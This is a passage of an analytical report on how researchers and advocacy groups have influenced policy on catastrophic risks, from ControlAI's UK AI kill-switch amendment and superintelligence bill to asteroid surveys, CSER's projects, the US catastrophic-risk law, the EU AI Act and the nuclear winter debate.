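After the briefings, the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk, and a committee approved another on advanced AI for Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Such debates put the subject on the record and require a minister to respond, but they don't change the law.

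The most ambitious result was an amendment to the UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, tabled it in March 2026 as new clause 12 (NC12). ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* confirms that the organisation worked on it with him. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists eleven co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent.

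NC12 would have let ministers take a power to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The conditions were that a network was compromised, an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and the result was a "catastrophic risk", defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise for a shutdown. The government would also have had to report to Parliament every six months on what might cause such an emergency, including AI systems that could escape human oversight, "described as 'superintelligent AI'".

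ControlAI had recruited supporters by talking about extinction, but the measure they proposed was about cyberattacks. It doesn't use the word "extinction", and it mentions superintelligence only near the end, as something for a report to consider. This may simply be good drafting, since an amendment has to fit the bill it amends. Still, even the best-known practitioners of explicit framing moderated it when they needed a clause that other MPs could support.

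MPs debated NC12 on 16 June. Hansard's record, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026), shows that Sobel argued mostly from familiar events. He cited a 2024 ransomware attack that disrupted more than 11,000 hospital appointments and cost at least £32.7 million, and said Anthropic's Mythos had since shown what a hacker could do with AI. He mentioned the race towards superintelligence only briefly. Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, was blunter and warned of systems acting outside human control with "extremely dangerous consequences for humanity". Luke Myer, a third Labour MP, also called for last-resort powers.

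Sobel had already told the House that he would not push the clause to a vote. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already let the government direct regulated organisations when a compromised network threatened national security. For instance, he said, the government could make an organisation stop using an AI model and isolate it. Sobel asked whether the minister would meet him and Ward to discuss it further, and Narayan said he "would be delighted to".

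NC12 therefore ended without a decision. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that the three amendments put to a vote that day each lost by at least 84 votes. The bill then passed the Commons without a division. If Sobel had forced a vote, he would almost certainly have lost as well, and his colleagues would have had to choose between him and the government. Withdrawing got him a private meeting with the responsible minister and a statement in Hansard that the existing powers can reach an AI model, which is a respectable result for a backbencher's amendment.

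It is much less than NC12 asked for. If Narayan was right about the existing powers, the main things lost were the emergency exercises, the shutdown equipment and the regular report on superintelligence. The bill already included the part of NC12 that overlapped with ordinary cybersecurity, but it left out the part motivated by concern about loss of control. ALLFED had the same difficulty with its 10% food shortfall.

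The idea came up again after the debate. In September, while the bill was before Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed his own amendment for a last-resort power to halt a runaway AI system, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. This fits what Kingdon calls "softening up".

### Asking for a ban

ControlAI's supporters then proposed an explicit ban. On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill that would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems in Britain. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government called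 the bill the wrong approach and declined to support it.

Sobel had introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher speak briefly for a new law. Bills that start this way seldom become law without the government's help, because the government controls most of the Commons' time. The second reading was set for Friday 13 November. On Fridays, such bills come after others on the agenda, and an objection from one MP can stop them.

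The letter gives a rough idea of how firm the earlier support was. ControlAI's statement had 93 signatories at Westminster in May. Even if everyone who signed the letter was among them, more than a dozen of the 93 had not endorsed a ban. That is a smaller loss than one might expect when the request changes from keeping a promise to prohibiting a technology. A supporter of explicit framing could fairly argue that people who had heard the full reason were ready for the larger step.

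The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Few of them can draft or approve anything now. They may still be useful, since a former minister knows which officials matter and can probably get a call returned, but the bill needed Burnham's agreement.

### Who meets ministers

lgonza and the co-author also went through the British government's own disclosures of ministers' meetings from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. They counted at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, there were 314 such meetings, almost five a week, and none with ControlAI. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there. Everyone from outside the industry had 28 between them.

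The contrast between 530 meetings and one is striking but exaggerated. More than fifty organisations shared the 530, averaging about ten each, and many of those meetings were presumably about investment, data centres or AI in hospitals rather than catastrophic risk. ControlAI had chosen to concentrate on backbenchers and peers, whose meetings the government doesn't publish, and had also briefed the prime minister's office. Ministers' political advisers don't have to disclose their meetings in the same way, and a conversation with one may matter more than a formal visit.

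Even allowing for all that, a minister in the department heard from the industry almost nine times as often as from everyone else. That ratio matters more than any one group's total. If Haas was right that governments often don't know which policy serves their interests, the people who explain the technology to them week after week greatly influence what they come to believe, even if nobody acts improperly.

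The pattern was much the same in Brussels, where Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten. Yet that December, European negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which places duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies had opposed some of those duties. Anyone predicting the outcome from the meeting count alone would have expected no such rules, though the law might have been stricter if the meetings had been more balanced.

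These disclosures therefore show reliably who meets ministers. Because governments publish them under a general rule, they aren't limited to the meetings that went well, as a campaigner's count might be. They don't record what anyone said or whether the minister listened. A company with thirty meetings may be losing an argument, and one with none may be content with current policy.

Sobel's exchange with Narayan suggests how a group without access to ministers might gain it. ControlAI persuaded an MP, who tabled an amendment. A minister had to answer it in public, and a meeting followed. But the invitation went to Sobel and Ward, and it took about a year and a half of briefings.

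### Canada and Washington

Campaigners used the same method in Canada. According to lgonza, the campaign that led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence there had one employee, who met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. The pace was much slower in Britain, where three people held 160 meetings in sixteen months, or about 40 a year each, but the British staff also had to maintain older contacts and work on debates and an amendment. Judging employees by the number of new meetings would discourage this later work.

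In the United States, a team equivalent to a little more than one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over about nine months. Most of those conversations were therefore with staffers. Congress has 535 voting members, so the team reached about one office in six.

Several American politicians have since proposed strong measures. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that a bill unveiled on 23 September would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill closely resembles what ControlAI wants and came two weeks after Sobel's bill in London, but there is no evidence connecting it to the briefings. A group that has visited 90 offices is likely to see some member of Congress soon do something it approves of, even if its visits had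 no effect.

Another Washington advocacy group, the small Center for AI Policy, lobbied Congress directly for AI safety laws and closed in 2025 after it failed to raise enough from donors. Segerie's figure of 3.6 researchers per advocate came from the center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, who had estimated that US AI governance employed the equivalent of about 200 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates. He had an obvious interest in that comparison, but his organisation's closure gives it some support.

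When such a group closes, its staff take their contacts with them, and congressional aides change jobs so often that a successor has to start almost from scratch. Closures also affect the evidence. ControlAI can publish a sixteen-month record because it had the money to continue that long. If several groups tried similar briefings and stopped early, the surviving record will make the method look better than it is. But if donors stopped funding work that takes years to show results, some of the groups that closed may have been doing well.

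### Counting who mentions the risk

Researchers can also count what people say in public. The United Nations invited submissions to its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and CeSIA searched all 1,534 for terms related to catastrophic risk. About 7% raised loss of control or a similar concern. Only about ten, fewer than 1%, described the danger in terms of extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. More than 200 called for red lines.

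More people who take part in AI governance may believe in existential risk than a search for mentions would find. Such a search would count the groups behind the joint submission that named no risks together with people who had never heard of the problem. The search matched exact phrases, so it would also miss a submission that described the danger in unusual words. The gap between 7% and less than 1% comes partly from such choices about what to count. And many of the 1,534 submissions must have come from groups that work on schools, languages or disability, and had other things to ask for.

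The figures are more useful to someone deciding whether to write a submission. Only about ten submissions address the subject, so an eleventh would be noticeable, whereas 200 already address red lines. UN officials might still notice a submission without acting on it.

The trend is clearer in the US Congress. By mid-2026, about 40 members, roughly 7% of the total, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. If the "handful" of early 2023 was four or five, the number had doubled about once a year. This is good evidence that the subject has become easier to raise, since politicians seldom repeat claims that make them look foolish. The increase is poor evidence about the cause, though, because while ControlAI and others were briefing offices, AI was also improving quickly, constituents were using it, and company executives were testifying about its dangers.

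A member of Congress who discusses loss of control may be dismissing it, or may have asked only one question about it at a hearing. CeSIA counted roughly three members who were pushing for AI safety even when it put them at some disadvantage. The Republican senator Josh Hawley is a plausible example. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to test their most advanced systems for scheming and loss of control before release, and would penalize those who refused, while his own party's administration was pressing for lighter rules.

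## Case histories of research that became policy

Most efforts to warn legislators about AI are too recent to show what happens to a measure after it passes. Warnings about asteroids have a longer history. Congress first heard about the danger in 1989, and NASA has since finished one survey of the sky and missed the deadline for another.

### Asteroid detection

In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid six miles wide had wiped out the dinosaurs. The next year, NASA gathered astronomers, engineers and military experts at Snowmass, Colorado, to discuss whether an impact could threaten civilisation. Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, recalls that the group, which included him, drafted a 90-page report that NASA never released. He asked those involved and concluded that the chairman, Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much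 and never finished the report. Some people had suspected that NASA suppressed it because it discussed using nuclear explosives in space.

In 1989, Chapman and another astronomer, David Morrison, described the danger from asteroids in a popular book. Chapman estimated that an object more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 100,000 years, a chance of one in a thousand per century. On 26 June that year, a group of House members interested in space had Morrison speak to about 25 congressional staffers, including Terry Dawson, who worked for Representative George Brown on the House science committee. The main professional society of American aerospace engineers then wrote a paper calling for a better search for asteroids and lobbied Congress for one. In 1990, at Brown's request, Dawson added a passage to NASA's authorisation bill directing the agency to hold two workshops, one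 on finding asteroids and one on deflecting them.

The passage said that a large impact was extremely unlikely but would have extremely large consequences, so it was "only prudent" to assess the threat. Its closest reference to extinction was "a danger to life on Earth". Brown was blunter in his opening remarks at a 1993 hearing, which Morrison (1999) reproduces in *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*. He granted that members would be sceptical, since no asteroid had ever killed a constituent, but said that diverting one "big enough to cause a mass extinction" would be among the most important accomplishments in human history.

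People who raised the threat of impacts risked ridicule. When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about it in a speech to the aerospace engineers, columnists mocked him, and he reportedly became angry with the aide who had arranged the speech. Scientists called this problem the "giggle factor". The workshop on deflection, held at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in early 1992, made it worse. Edward Teller and other supporters of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme were prominent there, and the organisers kept the press out. Journalists concluded that weapons designers were looking for a new enemy now that the Cold War was over. Chapman asked the organisers to leave his name off the workshop's report.

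Congress had asked NASA to do the work, but NASA was reluctant. Morrison chaired the committee on detection, which proposed six telescopes at a cost of $50 million, plus about $10 million a year to run them. Wesley Huntress, the official responsible for space science, thought the search would compete with the basic research he preferred. NASA printed few copies of the two reports and sent Congress watered-down summaries. A reported $1.5 million for existing searches had shrunk to less than $500,000 by the time NASA allocated it.

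In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 strike Jupiter. Brown's committee then amended the House version of NASA's bill to require a catalogue, within ten years, of every comet and asteroid over a kilometre wide that crosses the Earth's orbit. The comet opened a policy window for a proposal that scientists and a congressional staffer had spent five years preparing. The Space Review's *US space policy and planetary defense* treats the comet as the event that made the difference, because asteroid detection had lacked a strong coalition of supporters until then. But Morrison's talk, the order for workshops, the costed plan and the first hearing all came before the comet.

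Even then, NASA took another four years to start. The B612 Foundation, a nonprofit that works on asteroid defence, dates the start of the survey to 1998. That spring, an astronomer's mistaken warning of a possible impact in 2028 made headlines worldwide, and two disaster films about impacts followed in the summer. In his testimony to the House that May, *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (Chapman, 1998), Chapman described a threat to civilisation but added that "we can still sleep well at night".

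Legislators had once been wary of the subject, but the language of the law grew stronger over time. Lyman (2003), in *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists*, quotes an official at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, who still considered ridicule the biggest barrier. That July, *An Open Letter to Congress on Near Earth Objects* (2003) appealed to the leaders of the relevant committees, partly by citing the 1908 explosion over Siberia, which might have killed 500,000 people if it had happened a few hours later over a European capital. Two years later, Congress told NASA to look for much smaller objects, down to 140 metres. The findings in that law, which the U.S. Code's *Near-Earth Objects* reproduces, call these objects "a serious and credible threat to humankind" and mention the extinction of the dinosaurs.

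The National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* found that neither Congress nor the administration had sought new funds for the survey, so NASA took money from other programmes. NASA announced in 2011 that it had found over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. The deadline for the 140-metre survey was 2020, but a House subcommittee was still asking how far NASA had got in its 2025 hearing charter, *From Detection to Deflection*. In 2008, Congress also asked the president's office to recommend which agency should be responsible for deflecting an asteroid. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Clarifying the Planetary Defense Mission* (2021) criticised successive administrations for not answering.

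There is good evidence that researchers influenced the first step. Chapman gives the date of the meeting, the name of the staffer and the text that followed. But his account is mainly about himself and Morrison, and he admits he is guessing when he suggests that their publicity inspired the engineers' paper. Another possible cause is an asteroid that passed the Earth in 1989, which made headlines around the world and which a NASA press release wrongly described as a near miss. Brown, who had a physics degree, might also have taken up the subject anyway.

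Asteroids were also an easier subject than most. Astronomers could calculate the risk and agreed on it fairly closely. They wanted the telescopes anyway, and no industry stood to lose from cataloguing asteroids. Advocates for licensing AI have none of these advantages.

### Six projects from Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge has tried to influence several governments on several risks at once. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set it up in 2012. Rees sits in the House of Lords, which may have helped.

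In 2021, the centre published *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk* (Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes), a guide for researchers who want to do similar work. It draws on interviews with six of the centre's experts and one person who connects scientists with officials to describe six projects. An updated version, *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk* (Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues, 2024), adds what happened to some of the projects.

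| Project | Who could act | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| All-party parliamentary group for future generations | MPs and peers willing to join | The group formed and held events and an inquiry |
| Evidence on AI to a House of Lords committee | The committee | The committee cited a report that the centre had co-written |
| Bill on the welfare of future generations | Both houses of Parliament | Passed the Lords, ran out of time in the Commons |
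| System for spotting future health risks | World Health Organization | The organisation tried the system, with the centre's coaching |
| Advice to the Cabinet Office | Officials there | The centre presented its recommendations |
| Workshop on the Biological Weapons Convention | The states in the treaty | The centre submitted a report |

The World Health Organization's foresight system is the clearest case of an institution changing what it did. The researchers first studied the organisation's needs, then designed the system with its staff and shared authorship of the resulting publications. It was also the least dramatic project on the list, since it required no vote and nobody had to express concern about extinction.

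The guide mostly favours moderated framing. It recommends presenting proposals "in a palatable way", avoiding jargon and fitting the official's existing outlook. Researchers can instead try to change that outlook, but the guide calls this "a very tall order". Its checklist includes showing politicians that a recommendation won't lose them votes. It also advises researchers to tell officials plainly which numbers are estimates and which other work could receive less money if theirs receives more, though few advocates of any cause volunteer the second point.

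They would rather have a few committed MPs than many who would vote for an idea without prioritizing it. ControlAI has done nearly the opposite and collected as many signatures as it could. The approaches may suit different stages. Bills and amendments usually need one determined sponsor, as NC12 had in Alex Sobel, but a government is more likely to notice that sponsor if a hundred colleagues have already signed something.

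### The evidence for CSER's influence

British universities have a financial reason to claim influence. The Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that helps determine their public funding, gives credit for effects outside academia. In its 2021 entry on the centre, *Existential Risk: Building a Field and Influencing Policy*, Cambridge claims a significant effect on British and international policy.

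The best-supported claim is that the centre's research led to the parliamentary group. A student project at Cambridge led to a 2018 paper that recommended such a group, and the centre's researchers then set it up with MPs and peers. The group's coordinator testified that it would not exist without the centre's research. The coordinator is not a neutral witness, since the centre ran the group's secretariat for its first year, but the sequence of events makes the claim believable. All-party groups are informal, though, and while they can hold events and publish reports, they cannot change laws or spend public money.

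The claim about the bill is more doubtful. Lord Bird, the founder of the Big Issue magazine, introduced it and confirmed that neither his campaign nor the draft would have existed without the centre. But he already had a model in the law on the wellbeing of future generations that Wales passed in 2015. In another REF entry, the political scientist Graham Smith's research into citizens' assemblies is also said to have influenced the contents of the bill and the campaign. Both entries may be accurate, since one group could have helped start the bill and the other helped write it, but a tally of British research successes could count the same unfinished bill twice.

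Cambridge reports a significant influence on the European Commission's 2020 policy paper on AI, and supports this with a copy of the advice that the centre sent. The copy shows what the centre asked for, but judging its influence would require comparing drafts of the Commission's paper from before and after the advice arrived. Cambridge also says that OpenAI delayed publishing some results in 2019, in line with a recommendation in a report that the centre and others wrote on malicious uses of AI. But OpenAI employees helped write that report, so the company was partly following advice from its own staff.

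### Britain's resilience strategy

The centre spoke more openly about extinction when the Cabinet Office asked for evidence on a new national resilience strategy in July 2021, after the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic. Its reply, *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021), asked the government to name extreme and existential risks in the strategy's opening vision, to plan beyond 2030, and to study how dangers combine instead of taking them one by one. It also called for citizens' assemblies to help decide which risks deserve priority.

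This was less daring than it looks, because outsiders risk much less by repeating language that officials have already used. The Cabinet Office had treated catastrophic and existential risks as a separate category. The prime minister had quoted Toby Ord at the United Nations five days before the centre replied, and the government had promised in its AI strategy to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence".

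*From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (Boyd and Wilson, 2025) quotes a British government plan from 2025 that promises to map slow-building risks and the connections between them, which resembles the centre's third request. This is weak evidence of influence, because Covid-19 had taught many people that one crisis can set off others, and the centre was one of many respondents. The centre had also given written evidence (Avin, Sundaram and colleagues) to a House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks, whose members then made their own recommendations to the same government.

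### The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

American senators went further than British ministers and put researchers' vocabulary into law. The Senate committee said in its report on Rob Portman and Gary Peters's 2022 bill that some catastrophes could lead to human extinction. It cited a report by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish nonprofit that funds research on such risks, and a forecast by the National Intelligence Council, which advises the US government on long-term trends. Federal agencies helped with the technical drafting, and the committee approved the bill by voice vote.

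The footnotes show which work the committee's staff cited, but not who first suggested a bill or whether the staff had already decided to write one and then looked for support. It is also safer for a staffer to cite an intelligence agency to a sceptical colleague than to cite a foundation devoted to catastrophes, which may be why the footnotes include both.

Congress changed the wording slightly when it moved the measure into the defence act. The bill had covered events that could "destroy" civilisation, but the definition of global catastrophic risk in the U.S. Code covers only events that would significantly harm it or set it back. The law defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which is narrower than researchers' definition. The law also omits the proposed interagency committee. Instead, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA have to consult much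 the same officials, without a representative of the president to chair the discussion.

The law requires the department to report separately on how likely each threat is and how bad it would be, explain what limits its ability to judge, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. The first report was due on 23 December 2023. Pielke noted in *Global Existential Risks*, published on 13 November 2024, that the department had released it about two weeks earlier, some ten months late.

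The department and FEMA asked a research centre run by RAND, a large American policy institute, to write the assessment, according to a department explanation quoted by Pielke. RAND's table of contents shows that the assessment compares academic and official accounts of existential risk, and different interpretations of human extinction, before turning to the threats. Research had helped to produce a law that funded more research, which is a gain for the field but only a modest one for public safety.

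Another part of the law matters more for surviving a catastrophe. It requires the government to add to its existing disaster plans a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs even if several kinds of infrastructure fail for a long time. The department must then test the strategy in an exercise. This gives ALLFED an excellent opening, because the law obliges officials to think about how people would eat. The published assessment meets neither requirement, and FEMA's uncertain future makes the strategy and exercise less likely.

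The timetable is another weakness. After the first report, the law requires a new one only every ten years, so the next is due in December 2033. Estimates of the risk from supervolcanoes change little in ten years, but an estimate of the risk from AI made in 2024 is already badly out of date.

### Public pressure and technical advice in the EU AI Act

The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society used different methods but may have helped each other in Brussels. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in AI development. The Future Society, a nonprofit that advises officials on the details of AI rules, was working on the EU's AI Act at the time. One grantmaker in the field thinks the letter, though controversial, started a public conversation and gave officials the background they needed to make better use of The Future Society's advice.

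The idea is plausible. The European Parliament and the member states' governments were still negotiating the Act and could rewrite the Commission's proposal. In April 2023, a group of members of the Parliament working on the Act responded to the letter. They disagreed with some of its more alarmist statements but accepted that powerful AI needed serious political attention, and promised rules for such systems. An adviser with a draft of those rules could presumably get a meeting more easily that month than the month before.

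The letter can't have started the process, though. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, but governments had added some to their version by December 2022, three months before the letter. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and legislators would have had to deal with it whatever anyone published. The grantmaker's impression is also second-hand, and neither group could have tested what would have happened without the other.

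The final wording falls between the two extremes. The Act uses the term "systemic risk", which is familiar from banking, and puts extra duties on companies whose models pose it. Its preamble lists problems in keeping a model under control and aligned with human intentions among the possible dangers. The Code of Practice, which explains how companies can comply, goes further by naming loss of control as a risk they must assess. Legislators could vote for rules on systemic risk without taking a position on extinction, and the specialists who wrote the details could still cover it.

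One of those specialists was Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a research organisation in London. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), he was a vice-chair in drafting the part of the code on systemic risk, and colleagues advised the Commission's research centre on which models the Act covers. This is much firmer evidence of involvement than the letter, because the Commission gave him a formal role in the drafting. Many others also took part, including the companies that would have to follow the code.

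### New Zealand's missing hazards

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson offer a rare record of research that officials mostly didn't use. Boyd runs a research company and a charity that study global catastrophes, and Wilson is a professor of public health at the University of Otago. Since at least 2021 they have published proposals for New Zealand, including one for an independent commissioner for extreme risks who would answer to Parliament.

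New Zealand grows plenty of food and lies far from any likely nuclear war, so it could do better than most countries in a catastrophe. But it imports fuel, fertiliser and spare parts. Researchers who studied how the country would cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere concluded that the greatest danger was a long collapse in trade, which would leave farm machinery without fuel. They recommend making biofuel from local crops, planning shipping with Australia and guaranteeing basic needs in law. Much of this would also help in an ordinary fuel crisis.

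In August 2025, New Zealand's environment ministry and the prime minister's department published a draft briefing on the country's long-term resilience to hazards. Boyd and Wilson praised it for acknowledging that catastrophes can happen and for favouring preparation over repair. The draft covered major natural hazards and some biological and technological ones. It concentrated on local dangers, such as the country's own volcanoes, and left out nuclear war, large eruptions abroad and engineered pandemics.

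Short political horizons explain this less well than they might seem to, because departments in New Zealand prepare these long-term briefings independently of ministers, which gave officials unusual freedom to raise unpopular subjects. Boyd and Wilson suggest that the government's existing bodies deal with earthquakes and floods, and that none of them is suited to a disaster that starts on another continent and causes a diesel shortage in New Zealand. They also blame officials' reluctance to frighten the public. In their research, between 56% and 63% of New Zealanders supported new institutions for global catastrophic risks, which suggests that officials may be more nervous about the subject than voters are.

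Explicit framing probably wasn't the main problem, since Boyd and Wilson write mostly about trade, fuel and food. But they ask for a great deal. Their article covers nuclear war, fourteen kinds of global stress, citizens' assemblies and human cultural evolution. An official with a draft to finish might have found a two-page addition on fuel imports easier to use.

They also cite foreign examples to persuade their own government, and say that taking extreme risks seriously has become standard among comparable countries. They cite the United States as a country with dedicated institutions for these risks, although Congress dropped the committee that would have come closest to one. The law Congress passed achieved little in the United States, but it may still be of some use as a precedent in New Zealand.

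### Researchers who go to work in government

Researchers can also work in government. On secondment, they stay employed by their home institution, while a fellowship usually trains people who then look for jobs in policy. Researchers inside a department see drafts while they can still be changed and learn which colleagues have to approve them. However, they have to work on the department's priorities and can't campaign against its decisions.

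GovAI has built much of its work around this route. In 2025 it received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships, nearly double the year before, and accepted either 81 or 74 people, according to two different counts in its annual report. It added a programme in Washington to the one in London, and seconded staff to the British science and technology department and two people to the OECD's long-range planning team. In 2026 it planned a part-time course on AI policy for congressional and executive-branch staffers, who might otherwise have to learn the subject from lobbyists.

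GovAI reports that about 60% of its former fellows hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. Their employers include think tanks, AI companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the US Senate, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. Fewer than one in 200 applications succeeded, and those selected would often have found good jobs without the fellowship. Comparing fellows' careers with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a fairer idea of how much the programme adds.

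Jade Leung, who helped to found GovAI, had become the prime minister's adviser on AI and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute by November 2025. That month, she and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister who later answered Sobel in the Commons, spoke at a GovAI event in London. GovAI was offering ministers analysis and a respectable audience, while ControlAI, which had no disclosed meetings with Narayan's department, was asking them to regulate.

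Jess Whittlestone worked at CSER, where she contributed to both the resilience submission and the evidence to the Lords. She then joined the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that had helped CSER's researchers prepare to advise the Cabinet Office. TIME reported in 2023 that she spent much of her time advising British officials on technical details before that year's AI summit. She also warned that extreme risks were by then getting so much attention that inequality and disinformation might get too little. Advisers are probably easier to trust when they are willing to say this about their own subject.

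The influence of people who move into government is especially hard to measure. Official documents seldom name the staff who wrote them, and a civil servant who boasted of adding a paragraph would soon lose colleagues' trust. Moving people into government also raises the question of whose interests they serve, and journalists have asked this about donor-funded fellowships.

### Who gets the credit

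Nearly all these accounts come from people who stood to gain from them. Chapman wrote the history of his own campaign, Cambridge wanted a good score, and GovAI's donors read its annual report. Rios Rojas and colleagues list the difficulty of claiming credit among the disadvantages of policy work. In their checklist, they ask researchers to consider what would have happened without their involvement. This is the right question, but researchers are poorly placed to answer it about themselves.

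The question is also ambiguous when several groups push for the same policy at once. Suppose a law has a 20% chance of passing without outside help, 50% if either of two groups works on it, and 60% if both do. Together the groups add 40 percentage points. Each would have added 30 alone, which makes 60 in total, but each adds only 10 if the other is already at work, which makes 20. Now suppose neither group could change anything alone, but together they raise the chance from 20% to 50%, as a public letter and a technical adviser might. Each can then claim all 30 points, and a donor who believed both claims would count the same gain twice.

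The passage that Dawson added to the bill is convincing evidence of influence because it came soon after a meeting with a known date and called for much of what the scientists wanted. Officials could make influence easier to trace by publishing early drafts alongside the final text. Organisations could write down in advance which clauses they hope to change, then report all the results, including the changes nobody adopted. New Zealand is the only case here in which the researchers mainly described what officials had left out.

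The last column of the table is a judgement of how strong the evidence is that researchers made a difference. That evidence can be weak even where they did.

| Case | Who carried the idea | Who could act | Words used | What was adopted | Evidence that researchers made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Morrison, Chapman, aerospace engineers | Dawson and Brown in Congress, then NASA | Prudence about a rare disaster; later a threat to humankind | Surveys of objects over 1 km, then over 140 m | Good for getting Congress interested; weaker for the targets, which followed a comet impact |
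| CSER and Parliament | Students, CSER, Lord Bird | MPs and peers | The interests of future generations | An all-party group; the bill failed | Good for the group, doubtful for the bill |
| CSER and resilience | CSER, among many respondents | Cabinet Office | Existential risk, after officials had used the term | Some similar ideas in later plans | Weak |
| US Act of 2022 | Portman and Peters, citing a foundation and an intelligence body | Congress, then Homeland Security and FEMA | Global catastrophic and existential risk | An assessment, and a duty to plan for basic needs | Good for the vocabulary, weak for the decision to legislate |
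| EU AI Act | Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and others | Commission, Parliament and member states | A pause in public, "systemic risk" in the law | Duties on makers of the most powerful models | Weak for the letter; good for involvement in the later code |
| New Zealand | Boyd and Wilson | Officials in two departments | Trade, fuel, food and global catastrophic risk | None of the main global risks in the 2025 draft | Little sign of influence on the draft |
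| People in government | GovAI, CSER and their former staff | Departments that hire or host them | Whatever the department uses | Jobs, secondments and a share in drafting | Good for access, poor for effects on policy |

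## Case histories in which wording or messenger strained relations with government

People who blame a setback on wording have to show that it wouldn't have happened otherwise, just as campaigners who take credit for a law have to show that it wouldn't have passed without them. When a government becomes less friendly to researchers after a blunt warning, other possible causes include a change of government, lobbying, or an awkward discovery about who funded the warning.

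### Nuclear winter

In 1982, Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from cities and forests burning after a nuclear war could dim the sun for weeks. Five American scientists then studied how cold it might get, in a paper that became known as TTAPS, after their initials. The S stood for Carl Sagan, an astronomer made famous by his television series *Cosmos*. They estimated that a war using 100 megatons, a small part of the superpowers' arsenals, could cool the earth's surface by 20 to 40°C, according to GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors.

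Three of the five nuclear winter researchers worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director was terrified of antagonising the Reagan administration. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* describes how Sagan got the director to drop his objections. Sagan's fame, which later made him a target, helped get the research published.

Sagan went to the public before the journal *Science* published the paper on 23 December 1983. On 30 October, more than 10 million Americans received his article in the Sunday supplement *Parade*, whose cover carried the question of whether nuclear war would be the end of the world. In the article, *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) argued that leaders probably couldn't keep a nuclear war small once communications failed and they had minutes to decide the fate of millions. On 31 October, he told scientists and reporters in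 Washington that he wished his story were only "something invented to frighten children for a day", as Fellman recounts in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*.

*Nuclear Winter* (1985), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, criticized the theory's promoters for publicizing it weeks before any scientific journal had set it out. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, estimated that the promoters had spent at least tens of thousands of dollars on public relations, as well as meeting members of Congress.

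Martin also thought the papers leaned towards the worst case. The 100-megaton war required 1,000 bombs and cities of just the right size, though it sounded like 100 bombs on 100 cities. In a companion paper, the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and his colleagues said that humanity might die out, but they said so only in their summary and conclusion and never explained how everyone would die. Martin offered Tasmania as a counterexample because it is a southern island with hydroelectric power and many sheep. Later models gave milder results, which two prominent researchers called "nuclear autumn", though they didn't think this refuted the basic theory.

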